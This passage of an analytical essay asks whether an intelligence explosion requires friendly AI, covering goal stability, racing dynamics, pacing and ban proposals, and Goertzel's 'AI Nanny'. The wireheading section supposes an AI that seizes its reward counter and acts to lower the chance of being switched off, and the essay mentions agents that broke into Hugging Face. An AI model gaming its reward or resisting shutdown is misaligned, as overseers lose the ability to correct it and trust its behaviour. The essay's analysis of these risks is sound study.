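If friendly AI is impossible only because nobody can say what is good for people, an AI designed to make paperclips may not have the same problem. A programmer could write a paperclip counter in a few lines, copy it exactly into a new machine and check the result by counting, but nobody knows how to write a similar counter for human welfare. A complex goal also has more parts that could be lost in a redesign. If a goal has 200 independent parts and each has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, the whole goal will survive intact only about 13 times in 100. Losing a single part could be serious, for example if a successor kept every human value except respect for people's freedom.

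However, a simple target in training doesn't necessarily produce a simple goal. Salib gives the example of natural selection, which favoured our ancestors only for leaving descendants. People came to want food and sex instead, and before Darwin they didn't know that genetic fitness mattered. Learning that it did has changed their goals little. Salib doubts that many people would give up the goal of not starving for descendants who were 20 per cent more fertile.

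Salib expects much the same of trained AIs. Many goals lead to the behaviour that training rewards, so an AI will probably acquire one of these before the intended goal, and further training may build on it. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around, since it is easier to decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food than about the number of one's descendants. So the first AI able to improve itself probably won't have a goal as tidy as making paperclips.

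Even a simple goal can become unclear as an AI gets more intelligent. An AI built to make paperclips may never have had to decide whether a bent wire a millionth of a millimetre long, too small to hold any sheet of paper, counts as one. Its successor may decide differently than the original would have. Human values raise far more questions of this kind, but a friendly AI could at least ask people for the answers, as long as it still wanted to listen.

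Subliminal learning offers little evidence either way. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, a liking for cats passed to the student model but a liking for dolphins didn't, even though liking dolphins is no more complicated than liking cats.

Simple goals are probably easier for an AI to keep as it improves, mainly if someone has written the goal down explicitly, which isn't how developers make AIs today. But an AI with messy goals may also have an easier task than humans trying to build a friendly AI, since it can start its successor from a copy of itself. If either advantage is large enough, unfriendly AIs could improve themselves even if humans can't build a friendly one.

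### An AI that seizes its own reward

An AI might also stop improving because it had found an easy way to achieve its goal. During training, an AI gets a reward signal, a number that determines which behaviour the training strengthens. If an AI's goal became to maximise this number, it could set the number to its maximum and keep it there once it was able to take over the computer that stored it. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. Greater intelligence couldn't raise the number any further, so the AI would lose its main reason to improve itself.

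The AI might still have reason to protect its reward. If people had a 1 per cent chance of switching it off each year, it would receive maximum reward for about 100 years on average. If it became capable enough to cut that chance to 0.1 per cent, the average would rise to about 1,000 years.

Wireheading is a failure to keep a stable goal, and it can happen whether or not the goal is good for people. Whether developers reward an AI according to a survey of human happiness or a count of paperclips, it could end up caring about the measurement, falsify it and neglect the thing it measures. An AI that really wanted paperclips would leave the counter alone, because a false count adds no paperclips, and it would still have the same reason to become more intelligent. Salib notes that developers also tend to discard AIs that openly game their rewards early in training, which favours AIs that want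 something other than the reward. Wireheading could therefore prevent a singularity only if it happened to every AI capable of starting one.

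## Whether people would stop if friendly AI could not be built

An AI that has lost interest in improving itself, or that fears its own successors, can hold back an intelligence explosion only after somebody has built it. People could act earlier by refusing to build it, and they would have an excellent reason to refuse if every superintelligence would be a disaster for them. This is probably the most natural reason to think that a singularity depends on friendly AI.

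For the refusal to happen and last, friendly AI has to be impossible to build, people have to know this, and they have to be able to restrain one another. The impossibility itself matters least, because people act on what they believe. They might give up a singularity that would have gone well if they wrongly thought friendly AI was impossible, or start one that could only go badly if they wrongly thought it was possible.

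### Whether anyone would know

The impossibility proofs show that safety can't be guaranteed, but they leave open whether a safe machine could be built, so they are unlikely to persuade developers to stop. Developers would have to learn from experience that friendly AI is impossible, and experience is ambiguous. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributed incidents at the company partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments. The incidents resembled the Hugging Face break-in but were less serious. His explanation may well be right, but even if friendly AI were impossible, each failure would still have a particular cause that an engineer could find and fix, and the next failure would have a different one.

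In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's promise therefore depends on what Anthropic believes. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be safe, or why he expects the company to notice if it can't. Anthropic would have to conclude that AI can't be built safely against its commercial interest, and from evidence that could always be read more hopefully.

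For development to stop, every developer would have to recognise that friendly AI is impossible. If ten developers each have a 95 per cent chance of recognising this, and their judgements are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead by mistake. Somebody might also go ahead knowingly, as de Garis expected the supporters of artilects to do.

### Conitzer's game

Whether people who see the danger can hold one another back is a question for game theory. Conitzer took it up after an AI safety event in October 2026, where some people called the race to recursive self-improvement a Prisoner's Dilemma and others disagreed. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

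In Conitzer's game, two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other. Each process that somebody starts also does an expected amount of damage, r, to both players. If the damage from two processes adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B starts | B holds back |
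|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| A holds back | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, starting changes A's payoff by 1 − r, so A starts if r is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is worse than the 0 they would get by both holding back if r is above ½. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between ½ and 1. In Conitzer's example, r = ¾, so both players start and each gets −½. At r = ¼, both start and each gets ½, which is better than 0. At r = 3/2, a player who starts loses more than it gains, so neither starts.

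Since r is *expected* damage, it combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. Suppose a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the benefits are good. Then r = ¼ means a 2.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, r = ¾ means 7.5 per cent and r = 3/2 means 15 per cent. Ordinary disagreements about the risk are enough to move the players from one game to another. If friendly AI were impossible and both players knew it, r would be close to 10, and neither would start.

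But the damage may not add up. Perhaps a self-improving AI is dangerous whoever builds it or safe whoever builds it, in which case two processes are no riskier than one. Both players then get 1 − r if both start. With r = 3/2 the payoffs become:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −½, −½ | −½, −3/2 |
| A holds back | −3/2, −½ | 0, 0 |

Now A should do whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −½ by starting. If B starts, the damage will happen whatever A does, so A should start too and get the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase a hare.

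Conitzer prefers a story about two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. A candle in either half would burn down the whole building, so anyone living there alone would not light one. But someone whose neighbour lights candles every night gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Conitzer finds it crazy that two people would end up like this, and suggests they could only have drifted into it. They had always lit tiny candles, which did no harm, and then one day the shops sold only huge ones. Similarly, AI companies are used to everyone pressing ahead because doing so was fairly safe with weaker systems.

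How far must A trust B in order to hold back? If A thinks that B will start with probability q, holding back costs A an expected rq, while starting leaves it with 1 − r for certain. A should therefore start only if

q > 1 − 1/r

At r = 3/2, a one-in-three chance that B will start is enough to make A start. At r = 10, A should start only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that B will. Players who believe AI is more dangerous therefore need less trust in each other to hold back.

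Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere between these two. The same algebra covers a middle case in which a second process adds half as much damage as the first.

| What happens | Damage adds up | Second process adds half | Second process adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start, and both gain | r below ½ | r below ⅔ | r below 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | r from ½ to 1 | r from ⅔ to 1 | never |
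| Stag Hunt | never | r from 1 to 2 | r above 1 |
| Neither starts, whatever it expects of the other | r above 1 | r above 2 | never |

When r is above 1, two players who expect each other to hold back have no reason to start a process in any of the three versions. Knowledge of the danger could therefore stop an explosion, but only if both players believe that r is above 1. If A thinks r is 3/2 and B thinks it is ¼, B starts regardless, and in the version where a second process adds nothing, A then starts one too.

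This may be why people who fear AI build it. Infobae reports that a head of safety at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 per cent. For anyone who agrees and thinks extinction would be more than ten times as bad as the benefits would be good, r is above 1. They should hold back if the damage adds up across builders, but if it doesn't and they expect others to build too, they can keep building without contradicting themselves.

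The game probably makes the bad outcome look too stable when catastrophe is certain, because a player in it still gets the full benefit of starting. In reality, players would benefit only from profits made before the catastrophe. There would be some, since investors and customers pay for AI well before it is superintelligent.

Public statements by the heads of AI companies fit the Stag Hunt better than the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would want to go ahead even if the others paused, but would also have good reason to make the same statements in public.

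### Proposals to slow down or stop

The distinction matters because the two games have different remedies. Players in a Stag Hunt need only a good reason to expect restraint from each other, while players in a Prisoner's Dilemma also need somebody to punish whoever breaks the agreement.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, offers mainly reassurance. In July, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement would not itself delay a singularity, and it names no enforcer because its point is that the means of enforcement don't exist. But common knowledge is useful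 in a Stag Hunt, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary.

The signatories agree only to a limited extent, however. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments from some of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks having a plan is better than panicking. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take.

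Amodei also signed, and in September he went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Infobae observes that the only part of his plan Anthropic could carry out alone was letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Agreement among companies in democracies would need an exemption from American antitrust law, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would need a treaty like those that limited nuclear missiles. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest at the race, gave much the same diagnosis. Infobae criticizes Amodei for not committing the company to slowing down by itself.

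Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, partly answers this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests a law for the whole industry with a wait of 60 to 90 days, compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and safety thresholds. Under this law, the government could block training or release.

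These measures would delay a singularity in different ways. The waiting period ends after a fixed number of days, whether or not the model has been shown to be safe. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations of AI a year, a 60-day wait six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. Since training a large model takes months anyway, a 14-day wait adds little. As with Solomonoff's model, a fixed delay removes the vertical asymptote but leaves most of the explosion. A regulator with the power to block a model could hold it back indefinitely by demanding proof of safety, so the length of the delay would depend on what the regulator accepted as proof.

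On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a proposal that comes closer to requiring proof. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before exceeding each limit. Altman and Brockman want to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

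If friendly AI is impossible, then developers who applied this rule strictly should eventually reach a threshold they could never pass, and the explosion would stop there. But "sufficient" leaves room for judgement, as the proposal acknowledges. The test for the first threshold would mainly be whether people can monitor the model, and a model doesn't have to be friendly for people to monitor it. A model could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at predicting text. The proposal doesn't assign anyone to enforce the limits. OpenAI had been more specific in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested a cap on how fast capability could grow each year and an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

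Altman and Brockman also write that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. Their limits would therefore apply to a friendly superintelligence too, and might prevent a singularity that people could have survived.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would stop people from building superhuman AI if it worked. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This threshold is far lower than the usual one, since a machine that only matched people would count. The ban is permanent and makes no exception for a machine proved safe. Other advanced AI would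 have to wait until a new federal agency had written rules and begun reviewing models. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Casar as saying that the bill would also halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people, which is the mechanism of an intelligence explosion.

The Act has the strongest means of enforcement. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, companies that broke the rules would face dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Such penalties could make holding back the better choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with r = ¾, a player gains only ¼ by starting, so an expected penalty larger than ¼ is enough. Even if regulators caught only half of all offenders, a penalty worth more than half the benefit would deter them. The threat is weaker against a company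 that expects its superintelligence to protect it from any court.

American penalties don't bind foreign developers, so the bill relies on international agreements and export controls for them. The bill is also unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, but President Trump, who has resisted more oversight, remains in office.

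### Critics from both sides

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report his argument that compliance is a fixed cost, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a firm with many small custom models can't. This is a fair warning about how to write the rules, but it doesn't show that they would fail to slow the largest companies, where an intelligence explosion is most likely to begin. A law could exempt small models, as OpenAI suggested in 2023, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, because users can download them and remove the safeguards.

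Sacks had made a better objection in September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him as telling Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can agree not to build superintelligence. He also thinks the fear of lawsuits over dangerous products already gives them a reason to be careful.

The events of the autumn partly support him. Anthropic delayed a model, and OpenAI says that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, although this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Companies can evidently slow down without a law. But these pauses were short, and Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If only two companies were really at the frontier, and both thought r was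 above 1, Sacks's advice might be enough. With rivals close behind, a pause by the leaders may only change who starts. Lawsuits are also a poor deterrent against the worst outcome, because no one would survive to sue.

The rivals' behavior is hard to predict. One person quoted in Scientific American thought that Elon Musk "would never slow down", but Musk has said he would certainly slow down if he could. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

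Other critics think the companies' proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* collects several of them. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do in future. Approval would then only give dangerous work an official stamp. This argument seems to dismiss testing in general too easily, but it raises a serious problem for any rule that forbids an intelligence explosion until safety is proven. If no test can show that a model is safe, a regulator must either refuse every model or accept something less than proof.

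Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts Anthropic's sincerity. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen say there was no new law or real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, although the companies did sign a voluntary agreement at the White House.

A stricter scheme would need something that inspectors can count. Keep the Future Human, a set of policy proposals, gives as an example limits of 10²⁷ operations for training an AI and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. The American government would first tell companies to stop larger training runs, then introduce licences and press other countries to follow. If a chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run at the training limit needs 100,000 chips for nearly four months, which is hard to hide. But better methods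 need less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a system that needed 10²⁷ operations today would need about a thousandth of that in ten years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller projects.

### The AI Nanny

If people can't hold one another back, perhaps a machine could. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered this in a reply to Chalmers published in 2012, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* Goertzel's Nanny would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes, but would not become a superintelligence. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control of a great many robots.

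Its designers would give it a fixed set of goals. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened this work, and avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance. Its designers would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, by which time people might understand what they were doing.

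If the Nanny worked, it would be a friendly AI, since it would be superhuman and reliably good for people. There would be no singularity while it was in charge, and there might never be one if its designers left out the instruction to hand over power. So friendly AI could exist without producing a singularity.

A trustworthy Nanny looks somewhat easier to build than a friendly superintelligence, because its goals have to survive at only one level of intelligence, not through a long series of redesigns. This weakens the obvious objection that anybody able to build the first could also build the second. A friendly Nanny might be possible even if a friendly superintelligence isn't, and that is when a Nanny would be most useful. But its makers would still have to say what is good for people and get a superhuman machine to care about it, and a mistake would be very hard to undo once the machine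 controlled the world's robots.

The political obstacles may be harder still. A country that refused to sign a treaty on AI would be unlikely to welcome a foreign machine that watched everybody and could overrule its government. Building the Nanny by agreement would take at least as much cooperation as a ban, while building it without agreement would start a race in which somebody less patient might set off an intelligence explosion before the Nanny was ready. Sparrow's objection also applies, because people under a benevolent Nanny would still have a master for up to two centuries.

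The Nanny would prevent a singularity because it would not try to become more intelligent and would be strong enough to stop anyone from building a smarter AI. It would not need to be kind to do this. A limited machine whose only goal was to guard its supply of paperclips might suppress every rival AI just as thoroughly.

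## How the two claims are run together

Goertzel's Nanny would be a friendly AI that prevented a singularity, which makes no sense to anyone who assumes that the two must come together. Many writers encourage that assumption, either by including a good outcome in the definition of "singularity" or by treating a doubt about one claim as a doubt about the other. But several texts whose titles suggest that they confuse the claims actually keep them separate.

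### A singularity that is good by definition

In 1991 the futurist Mark Plus used "Singularitarian" for anyone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean someone who tries to bring one about. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky described the event as possible, beneficial to the world and something to work towards. That is a reasonable creed for a movement, but it is a poor definition of the event because it leaves out anyone who is certain that a singularity is coming and will kill everybody. A conditional version of the creed would be sound: if a singularity is coming, people have good reason to try to guide it.

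The forum post *How to get that Friendly Singularity* keeps the two claims separate. The word "friendly" in its title implies that a singularity could also be unfriendly. The post predicts superhuman intelligence within this century unless a technological disaster ends civilisation first. It treats good values, and their stability while the AI modifies itself, as further requirements that people might fail to meet.

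Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularize the singularity, and his definition of it is more neutral than his reputation suggests. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes a period, neither utopian nor dystopian, in which technological change irreversibly transforms human life. His optimism appears in his forecast that people and computers will essentially merge around 2045, which would make people the superintelligence and remove the need to make a separate one friendly.

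That step fails if machines become superintelligent on their own. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky explained to the science journalist John Horgan why this might happen, comparing enhanced people to a horse with powered robotic legs. Engineers had been building cars for a hundred years before they could start to fit a horse with such legs, and the horse would still lose a race against a car. Zvi makes the same point about chess in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. Teams of people and programs beat programs alone for a short time, until the people no longer added anything. Kurzweil's hope is better as a claim about one route, in which a singularity that began with enhanced people might keep human values if those people kept up with the machines.

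Zvi was replying to Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* is the best-known recent example on the hopeful side. It ends with the wish that humanity may scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, treats Altman's title itself as persuasion because it suggests a big but manageable impact.

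"Gentle" can mean slow or harmless, and Altman mostly argues that the singularity will be slow. People quickly got used to AI that writes beautiful paragraphs, and he expects later wonders to become routine too. He writes that people can adapt to almost anything, and Zvi replies that nobody adapts to a decapitation. Slow changes can also be terrible, and people getting used to helpful tools is poor evidence of how a superintelligence would treat them.

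The full essay is more careful than its title. Altman's suggested path begins with solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems act "towards what we collectively really want over the long-term". He therefore presents a good outcome as something people still have to secure. He could defend the claim that a singularity might be gentle if they succeed. Zvi complains that Altman says nothing about how to do it and leaves "society" to answer the hard questions. Altman's own example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their long-term preferences. Feeds spread across the world anyway, so misalignment evidently doesn't stop a technology from succeeding.

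In July 2026, Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he expects superintelligence to be "hugely positive" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk also announced the singularity that month, in reply to a post about recent advances, including the Hugging Face break-in.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with them but made the opposite mistake. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity would partly involve "losing control of the AI" and partly an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down, which is a good reason to deny that they had become independent. But obedient systems could carry an intelligence explosion all the way through to superintelligence,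 and if loss of control is part of the definition, that would not count as a singularity.

### One institute for both

Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of AI. When he stopped believing that a superintelligence would automatically be benevolent, it turned to friendly AI but kept its name. So for over a decade, one of the main organisations working on friendly AI had "Singularity" in its name. From 2006 it also ran a conference called the Singularity Summit.

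Horgan admits that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. Yudkowsky rejects both Kurzweil's use of computing trends to predict when AI will arrive and his idea of merging people with machines. He also says that outcomes are "not good by default".

MIRI (2013) announced the institute's present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute had just sold the Summit to Singularity University, which trains leaders to deal with accelerating change, and had agreed to rename itself so that people wouldn't confuse the two organisations. Researchers had also told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that an organisation's activities may change.

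The institute's announcement of its new name doesn't give separating friendly AI from the singularity as a reason for the change, but other people did dislike the word "Singularity". The forum post *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* welcomed the change because the word had "pretty much lost its meaning". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* describes its author's embarrassment at mentioning the institute, because the first word of its name set off "insanity alarms" in listeners. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he had stopped using "Singularity", which he called a "suitcase word" with too many incompatible meanings.

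The institute's mission throughout the change remained "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". That benefit would not need ensuring if it were certain, so the institute's name ran the two claims together, but its thinking did not. It is a mistake to infer that two ideas must be true or false together because the same people work on both. A listener who thought the word "singularity" sounded crazy might dismiss the work on friendly AI without hearing what it was. The two ideas are more loosely linked, in that people have a stronger reason to work on friendliness early if an intelligence explosion is likely.

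### One list for both

The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, also from MIRI, covers both subjects in separate chapters. It suggests several reasons why an explosion might never occur, including hidden technical obstacles, a nuclear war, an asteroid and a stable worldwide dictatorship, but the impossibility of friendly AI is not among them. The chapter on friendly AI says that many designs capable of an explosion "would not have a 'slot'" for a goal such as being friendly. A system made by artificial evolution or reinforcement learning would end up with some goal, but it might be very hard to predict which. Together, the chapters show that MIRI expected an explosion to be possible with designs that people couldn't make friendly.

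*14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* (Sotala, 2007) puts all its objections in a single list, and the slashes in the title make three subjects look like one target, but the objections bear on different claims. According to a 2022 notice, the article is outdated and nobody uses the term "Friendly AI" any more.

| Objection | What it would count against | What could still be true |
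|---|---|---|
| There are limits to everything | Technological change that accelerates for ever | An explosion that stops at a physical limit |
| There is no such thing as a human-equivalent AI | A precise "human level" | Machines better than people at nearly everything |
| A superintelligence could remove human tampering | An AI that stays friendly | A singularity, which the objection takes for granted |
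| "Friendliness" is too vaguely defined | Designing a friendly AI on purpose | An explosion driven by an AI with some other goal |
| The idea of a hostile AI is anthropomorphic | An AI that hates people | Harm from an AI that is indifferent to them |
| Development will be gradual | A sudden explosion | A superintelligence that arrives slowly |

The objection about tampering shows the problem best. Its premise is a superintelligence that rewrites itself, and its conclusion is that "we cannot build Friendly AI". Because it assumes a superintelligence, it can't count against the possibility of one. Sotala answers that being able to change a goal is no reason to want to change it. Parents didn't choose to love their children, but they don't want to stop.

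Sotala grants that "friendliness" is too vague and sees this as a reason for more research. A reader who tallies all fourteen objections together might count this one against the singularity too, although it has no bearing on whether machines can improve themselves. A mixed list can show that the subject deserves attention, but a reader who wants to know whether a singularity is likely has to pick out the objections that concern it.

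### From doubts about friendliness to no singularity

Few writers seem to argue outright that a singularity won't happen because friendly AI is impossible, perhaps because the argument looks weak when stated plainly. Hugo de Garis came close in 2012. He thought nobody could guarantee that an artilect would stay friendly, and that politicians would therefore outlaw such machines whatever the Singularity Institute told them. 33rd Square quotes him summarizing their attitude as "artilects are never to be built, period!"

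If such a ban held, the lack of a guarantee would have prevented a singularity. But a politician's wish for a ban doesn't make it hold. 33rd Square compares the argument to saying that nobody will ever clone a human because the law will forbid it.

De Garis didn't rely on the ban either, since he expected a war over artilects. He mentioned the politicians only to show that paying for research into friendliness was pointless. Even that conclusion doesn't follow, because if a ban might fail, people could badly need the research. His doubts about friendliness support only the claim that governments would have a strong reason to forbid superhuman AI.

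### From doubts about an explosion to no danger

Sceptics more often reason in the other direction. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) describes both *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as resting on a chain from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. El Louadi finds no example of sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and argues that this calls for scepticism about "near-term existential catastrophe".

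El Louadi's paper treats unemployment, bias and the concentration of power as urgent, and argues that talk of extinction distracts governments from them while letting the biggest companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety. It argues separately against lethal misalignment, on the grounds that ordinary techniques have greatly reduced the rate of catastrophic failures. But its table of risks goes straight from these present harms to superintelligence, and omits catastrophes caused by an AI that is very capable but not superintelligent.

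The legal scholar John Danaher had filled that gap in a 2012 blog post, which tried to break the subject down more simply than Chalmers had. Danaher noted that AI merely more intelligent than people would also pose many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, though they might be less severe. He added that even a machine with little general ability would be bad enough if it were very good at killing.

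Some invented numbers show how much an explosion can matter without being the whole danger. Suppose the chance of an intelligence explosion is 20 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe if one happens is 50 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe without one is 5 per cent. The total risk is then

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

or 14 per cent. Proof that an explosion was impossible would cut this to 5 per cent, so more than a third of the danger would remain. El Louadi's evidence, if it is good, supports a reduction of that kind.

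Not all of it is good. El Louadi reports that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But nobody can score more than 100 per cent on a test, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks. A model that improves from 92 to 96 per cent has gained only four points but makes half as many mistakes. The paper's claim that people remained in charge of every stage of AI development has also aged quickly, since METR's estimates suggest that AI assistance now accounts for much of the speed-up at Anthropic. El Louadi is still right that nobody has seen an explosion of the kind that Good described. (Thorstad's objections to one are more careful, and concern growth rather than danger.)

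Yudkowsky kept the two claims separate when he described to Horgan the worlds in which his institute's work would be unnecessary. The first has "no intelligence explosion and no superintelligence". He had to rule out superintelligence as well, because one that people built slowly and by themselves could be just as unfriendly. In another, the methods people develop to control weak AI also work on superhuman AI. He called this possibility "logically distinct" from the first.

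### Why the two are easy to confuse

The same few people wrote most of the early work on both questions. Good put the explosion and the need for control in neighbouring sentences, though later authors often leave out the second. The subtitle of Vinge's 1993 essay, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, covers both subjects but doesn't assume that people will survive. Chalmers argues for an explosion before he turns to the machines' values, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis amounts to a warning against inferring a machine's goals from its intelligence. These authors mostly keep the two claims apart, but a reader who finds both in the same books may treat them as one.

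Danaher's post prevents the confusion simply by dividing the subject into three theses: that there will be an intelligence explosion, that AI more intelligent than people will probably be unfriendly, and that creating such an AI is unavoidable. A person can accept any of these to some degree and doubt the others. Someone who expects an explosion and thinks that intelligence brings virtue should want it as soon as possible. If that person stops believing that intelligence brings virtue, the explosion will seem much less welcome but just as likely.

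The two claims are also easier to confuse because they are related. A *good* singularity requires friendly AI or a substitute for it, such as reliable human control of a superintelligence that doesn't itself care about people. If neither is possible, no good singularity will happen. Without the word "good", that conclusion still sounds right but doesn't follow, because a bad singularity has not been ruled out.

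Detail can also make a story seem more likely. As with *AI 2027*, each added detail actually makes it less likely, but Yudkowsky reminded Horgan that people often judge the opposite. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of experts estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations with Moscow would break down completely. Another group estimated the chance of the breakdown alone. The first group gave the higher figure, presumably because an invasion explains a breakdown. A singularity in which machines cure every disease is likewise a better story than an intelligence explosion alone, so it can seem more likely even though it requires more to go right.

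### What the confusion costs

Forecasts are hard to compare when "singularity" covers several events. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* answers the question of when an intelligence explosion will happen by listing Kurzweil's date for human-level AI (2030), an Intel executive's date for a merger of human and artificial intelligence (2048) and Yudkowsky's date for an explosion (2060). It also cites a survey in which the median expert, assuming massive new funding, gave even odds of superintelligence by 2045. Averaging these dates would be meaningless because they are for different events.

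Running the two claims together can also make bad news look good. Suppose a forecaster gives a singularity a 60 per cent chance this century and thinks it would have a one in three chance of being good. That means a 20 per cent chance of a good singularity and a 40 per cent chance of a bad one. The forecaster then learns that friendly AI is impossible and that nothing else could make a singularity good. Unless this discovery makes people or machines hold back, the chance of a bad singularity rises to 60 per cent. A forecaster who had run the claims together would instead lower the chance of any singularity to zero and feel relieved.

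Government policy can depend on the same distinction. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects superintelligence soon and thinks that whoever builds it first will be able to overpower everyone else. The "extinction" camp largely agrees about the pace of progress but expects people to lose control of the superintelligence. The "replacement" camp expects slower, less radical change, with AI taking over much human work, but still worries about concentrated power and mass manipulation.

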